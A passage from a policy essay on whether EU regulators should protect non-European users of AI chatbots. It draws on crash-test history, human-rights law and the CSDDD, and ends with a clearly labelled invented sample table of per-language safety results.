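India's crash-test rules took effect for new models in October 2017. Autocar India's *Every Indian car, SUV tested by Global NCAP under new protocols* (2024) reports that half of the 18 Indian-made models tested since July 2022 had earned five stars, even though the test had become harder. Publicity was only part of the cause. In Autocar Professional's *Latest Global NCAP tests reveal made-in-India cars can be made safer*, Global NCAP's president, David Ward, credits the government's standards with helping to eliminate new zero-star cars. Latin America has had independent crash tests too, but a Chevrolet still scored zero there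 in 2024. Lampinen's *Latin NCAP flags ‘government indifference’ behind more 0-star results* reports that the region's testing body blames "government indifference".

India got safer cars without a foreign regulator ordering them. Charities paid for crash tests, customers could compare the results, and India's government then wrote its own rules. This is evidence that people abroad don't need EU regulators to protect them, at least in a country with a huge market and its own crash laboratories. The same may not be true of Malawi, which has neither.

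AI testers can copy part of Global NCAP's method, because they can buy access to a chatbot as easily as it bought cars. But they can't use the same test everywhere. A crash causes the same injuries in Delhi as in Berlin, while a medical test written in Berlin may include no questions about malaria. Car makers can also recover the cost of an airbag by charging the buyer, but an AI company earns little from someone who uses a free chatbot in Swahili, however safe it is.

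### Why a regulator might owe something to people abroad

Supporters of a duty to protect users abroad can point out that the regulator has leverage over the company, the company profits from those users, and the harm is foreseeable. Researchers have published evidence since 2023 that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, so no large provider can plausibly claim it could not have known.

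The arguments from leverage and from profit point to different regulators. Most leading providers make their decisions and pay much of their tax in the United States, so the argument from profit applies more to Washington and Sacramento than to Brussels. The Commission's only connection to a Kenyan who uses an American chatbot is that it could help. The EU could also help people in India by refusing to let Renault sell cars in Europe until it fitted bigger airbags there, but few people think it must. A duty based on leverage therefore needs limits. It is most convincing when the harm is severe, the remedy costs little, and the victim's own government can't reach the company.

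International standards place more responsibility on companies than on regulators. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should identify, prevent and reduce the harm they do to human rights, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)71* describes. The principles apply wherever a company operates and give priority to the most severe harms, so a provider that followed them would have to consider its model's medical advice in Swahili. But they aren't binding, and their official commentary explains that human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad nor forbids it.

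The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but it gives governments a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies. Governments must "address" the risks that companies create, but they can do so through voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Stoyanova concludes from the negotiating documents that the level of protection fell during the talks (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

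The EU ratified the convention in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the declaration in which the EU promises to apply the convention, through the AI Act, to companies that market or use AI systems "in the European Union". The convention therefore adds little for users in Kenya. The database lists no other ratification, no date of entry into force, and no African country among the signatories.

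### Does the due diligence directive cover a chatbot's users?

The EU law with the best chance of covering harm abroad applies to very large companies generally, not to AI in particular. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the due diligence directive, requires these companies to look for and deal with harm to human rights and the environment. After cuts in February 2026, it covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Google and Microsoft are well above the threshold for foreign companies, but a European AI company with 1,000 employees would normally be too small to be covered.

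The directive was written with factories, mines and farms in mind, and it clearly reaches harm outside Europe. It covers a company's "own operations", its subsidiaries, and business partners in its "chain of activities". After a product leaves the company, that chain includes only partners who distribute, transport or store it on the company's behalf, and does not include what customers do with it.

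BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, argues that harm from the design of an AI system can still count as part of the developer's own operations. This is a good argument for a hosted chatbot, because the provider trains the model, decides what it should refuse, and generates every answer on servers it controls. The amended directive also defines stakeholders to include people whose rights a company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect, and doesn't require them to live in Europe.

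However, if every effect of a product counted as part of the maker's operations, the law's narrow list of later activities would have little purpose. Before the law was final, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* asked lawmakers to protect people from technology after the point of sale. Lawmakers did so only in part. The argument also weakens as the provider's control decreases. If a Malawian clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computer, the model's answers are hard to describe as part of the developer's operations.

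A lawyer for the woman in Nairobi would also have to show an "abuse" of a human right, because the directive covers impacts that result from one. The right to life is on the directive's list, but a court might not accept that an unintended error about a malaria drug is an abuse. The case would be stronger if the provider had measured a high rate of dangerous answers in Swahili and done nothing.

The provider could also reply that it had complied with the AI Act. More specific EU laws take priority over the directive where they conflict with it, but BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* finds it unclear whether the AI Act or the directive should prevail. For Kenyan users there may be no conflict, because the AI Act has no specific rule about everyday medical advice abroad.

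Nobody can bring this case to a regulator soon. Companies don't have to comply with the CSDDD until July 2029, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. Accountancy Europe's *Open Public Consultation on the CSDDD Guidelines* (2026) shows that the Commission was still consulting on its guidelines in August 2026. Stating in those guidelines whether "own operations" include a hosted chatbot's answers would settle more than any new declaration, although only a court could give a final interpretation.

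### Who gave Brussels the right?

Even if the law allowed the Commission to act, the people it meant to help might object. At the United Nations in September 2026, many governments asked for a say in AI rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted the same for Africa, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem.

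National leaders disagreed about what the rules should be. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

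Dar's warning also applies to language tests, though Dar was not discussing them. Suppose the EU required a provider to test its model in Urdu before offering it to Urdu speakers. Germans might get the new model in March and Pakistanis in September, because of a rule that Pakistan had no part in writing. If the old model gave worse medical advice, the delay could hurt people.

Mottley's principle also counts against the present arrangement, since Barbados has no say when a company in San Francisco decides which languages to test. A regulator can largely avoid deciding for other countries by requiring information rather than setting conditions for release. Pakistan would get the model in March, along with its failure rate in Urdu, and could decide for itself whether to restrict it.

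Groups outside government also have a claim to be heard. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". It calls for an end to corporate impunity and for the use of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which richer countries carry more of the burden. If applied to language testing, this principle would require rich countries to help pay for the tests, but it wouldn't entitle them to decide what counts as safe.

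Choosing whose standard to enforce is hardest for speech. Suppose a gay teenager in Uganda, which has severe laws against homosexuality, asks a chatbot in Luganda where to get confidential HIV treatment. A European tester would probably want the model to help, while a Ugandan official might call the answer illegal. The EU would override Ugandan law if it enforced its own standard, but enforcing Uganda's would mean making an American company refuse the teenager health advice.

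A regulator could limit the duty to harms that nearly every country recognises, such as wrong drug doses, encouragement of suicide and sexual material involving children. This would leave out some of the worst dangers. Posts like those that preceded Meareg Amare's murder in Ethiopia can lead to deaths, but during a civil war the government may be one of the sides disputing which posts are dangerous.

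Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. At the hypothetical $200,000 per language used earlier for testing and repairs, covering 100 languages would cost $20 million. Google could afford that but a small start-up could not, so any duty should depend on the company's size. The developer would bear this cost, whereas local firms bear the compliance costs when their governments copy EU law.

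The greater danger is that the company leaves a market where compliance would cost more than the company earns there. It might block Nigeria, or delete Hausa from its list of supported languages while the model continues to answer in Hausa. Any duty to test and repair carries this risk, but a duty to publish results carries much less of it, because a company that hasn't tested a language can say so for free.

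### Five remedies

| Remedy | Burden | Legitimacy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results for each language | Low | High, since each country draws its own conclusions | Moderate, if buyers, journalists or officials use the figures |
| Test every language in which the product is marketed | High | Disputed, if a foreign regulator sets the standard | Strong for languages that remain, none for those that companies drop |
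| Give an opinion when another state asks | Moderate, mostly for the regulator | High, if that state chooses the questions | Strong, but for few cases |
| Pay for local testing | Moderate, for the funder | High, if the funder doesn't control the results | Good at finding faults, weak at getting them fixed |
| Recognise each other's tests | Low | High, if recognition runs both ways | Small until somebody requires tests |

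**A duty to test every marketed language** looks the most protective, but its reach depends on how "marketed" is defined. If it means the languages used in advertisements and menus, a company can avoid testing a language by removing it from them. It works better to count users. The duty could apply to any language in which a model has at least 100,000 monthly users, which the provider can measure from its own traffic, though this would still exclude speakers of smaller languages.

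**Opinions on request** would use the EMA's approach for AI. The AI Office could test a model on questions Kenya's health ministry chose, and Kenya would decide what to do with the result. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks in the Union, so it probably couldn't demand a company's internal records for Kenya's purposes without a change in the law, but it could pay for ordinary access. Staffing would limit this work more than legal powers would. If each request took four people three months, and the 36-person evaluation unit could spare four people, it would complete four requests a year.

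**Money for local testing** would do more. At $20,000 per audit, testing five subjects in 20 languages would cost $2 million a year, so a single €15 million fine under the AI Act would pay for several years. But auditors in Nairobi would still need an answer from the provider. The EU could legally require providers to reply to qualified foreign auditors within 90 days, the deadline suggested earlier. This would use the EU's leverage without giving it control over the verdict.

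**Mutual recognition** means that countries accept each other's test results. Kenya could rely on a European test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the AI Office could accept a Kenyan test in Swahili instead of commissioning its own. Companies would save money on repeated tests. But the EU's existing agreements on inspecting medicine factories are with rich countries such as Japan and Switzerland, and AI agreements might follow the same pattern. Recognition also doesn't help with everyday medical advice while neither side requires anyone to test it.

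Publishing test results is the best place to start, because it makes the other remedies work better. Officials in Malawi can't sensibly request an opinion, and a funder can't choose which languages to pay for, without knowing what providers have already tested.

### What a disclosure could look like

The table below is a sample for an imaginary model. All its figures are invented.

| Language | Monthly users | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous medical answers | Who wrote the medical questions |
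|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 million | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) | British and American doctors |
| Portuguese | 60 million | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | Brazilian doctors |
| Swahili | 4 million | 9 of 300 (3%) | 24 of 300 (8%) | 21 of 300 (7%) | Kenyan nurses |
| Hausa | 1 million | 0 of 30 (0%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | Not tested | – |
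| Chichewa | 200,000 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | – |

The Swahili row should worry the provider most. Its 7% rate of dangerous medical answers has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap with English. If one in 20 Swahili users asked a medical question each month, and the questions resembled those in the test, the model would give

4,000,000 × 5% × 7% = 14,000

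dangerous answers a month. An average over the three tested languages, weighted by users, would be 1.1% and would hide this almost completely.

Hausa appears to have the best safeguards, with a 0% failure rate, but with only 30 requests the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The model also refused 40% of harmless requests in Hausa, so some of its apparent safety is probably just reluctance to answer in that language. A column for the number of requests prevents a company from presenting 0% on a small sample as an achievement.

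The medical column would be cheap to fill in. At the doctors' rates used earlier, scoring 300 answers in each of 100 languages would cost $180,000, not counting the expense of writing the questions and finding the doctors. The table should omit results on biological weapons because they would help an attacker.

A company could still choose easy questions. The regulator could ask it to publish a random tenth of the questions after each test, and local auditors could compare the company's results with their own.

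Kenya's health ministry could cite the Swahili row and refuse to buy the model until the rate fell. Malawi's government would learn that nobody had tested Chichewa and could ask for an opinion. Few patients would see the table, so the provider could also put a short notice above medical answers in Chichewa, saying that nobody has checked the model's advice in that language. A mother with a feverish baby and no clinic nearby might still have to rely on the answer.
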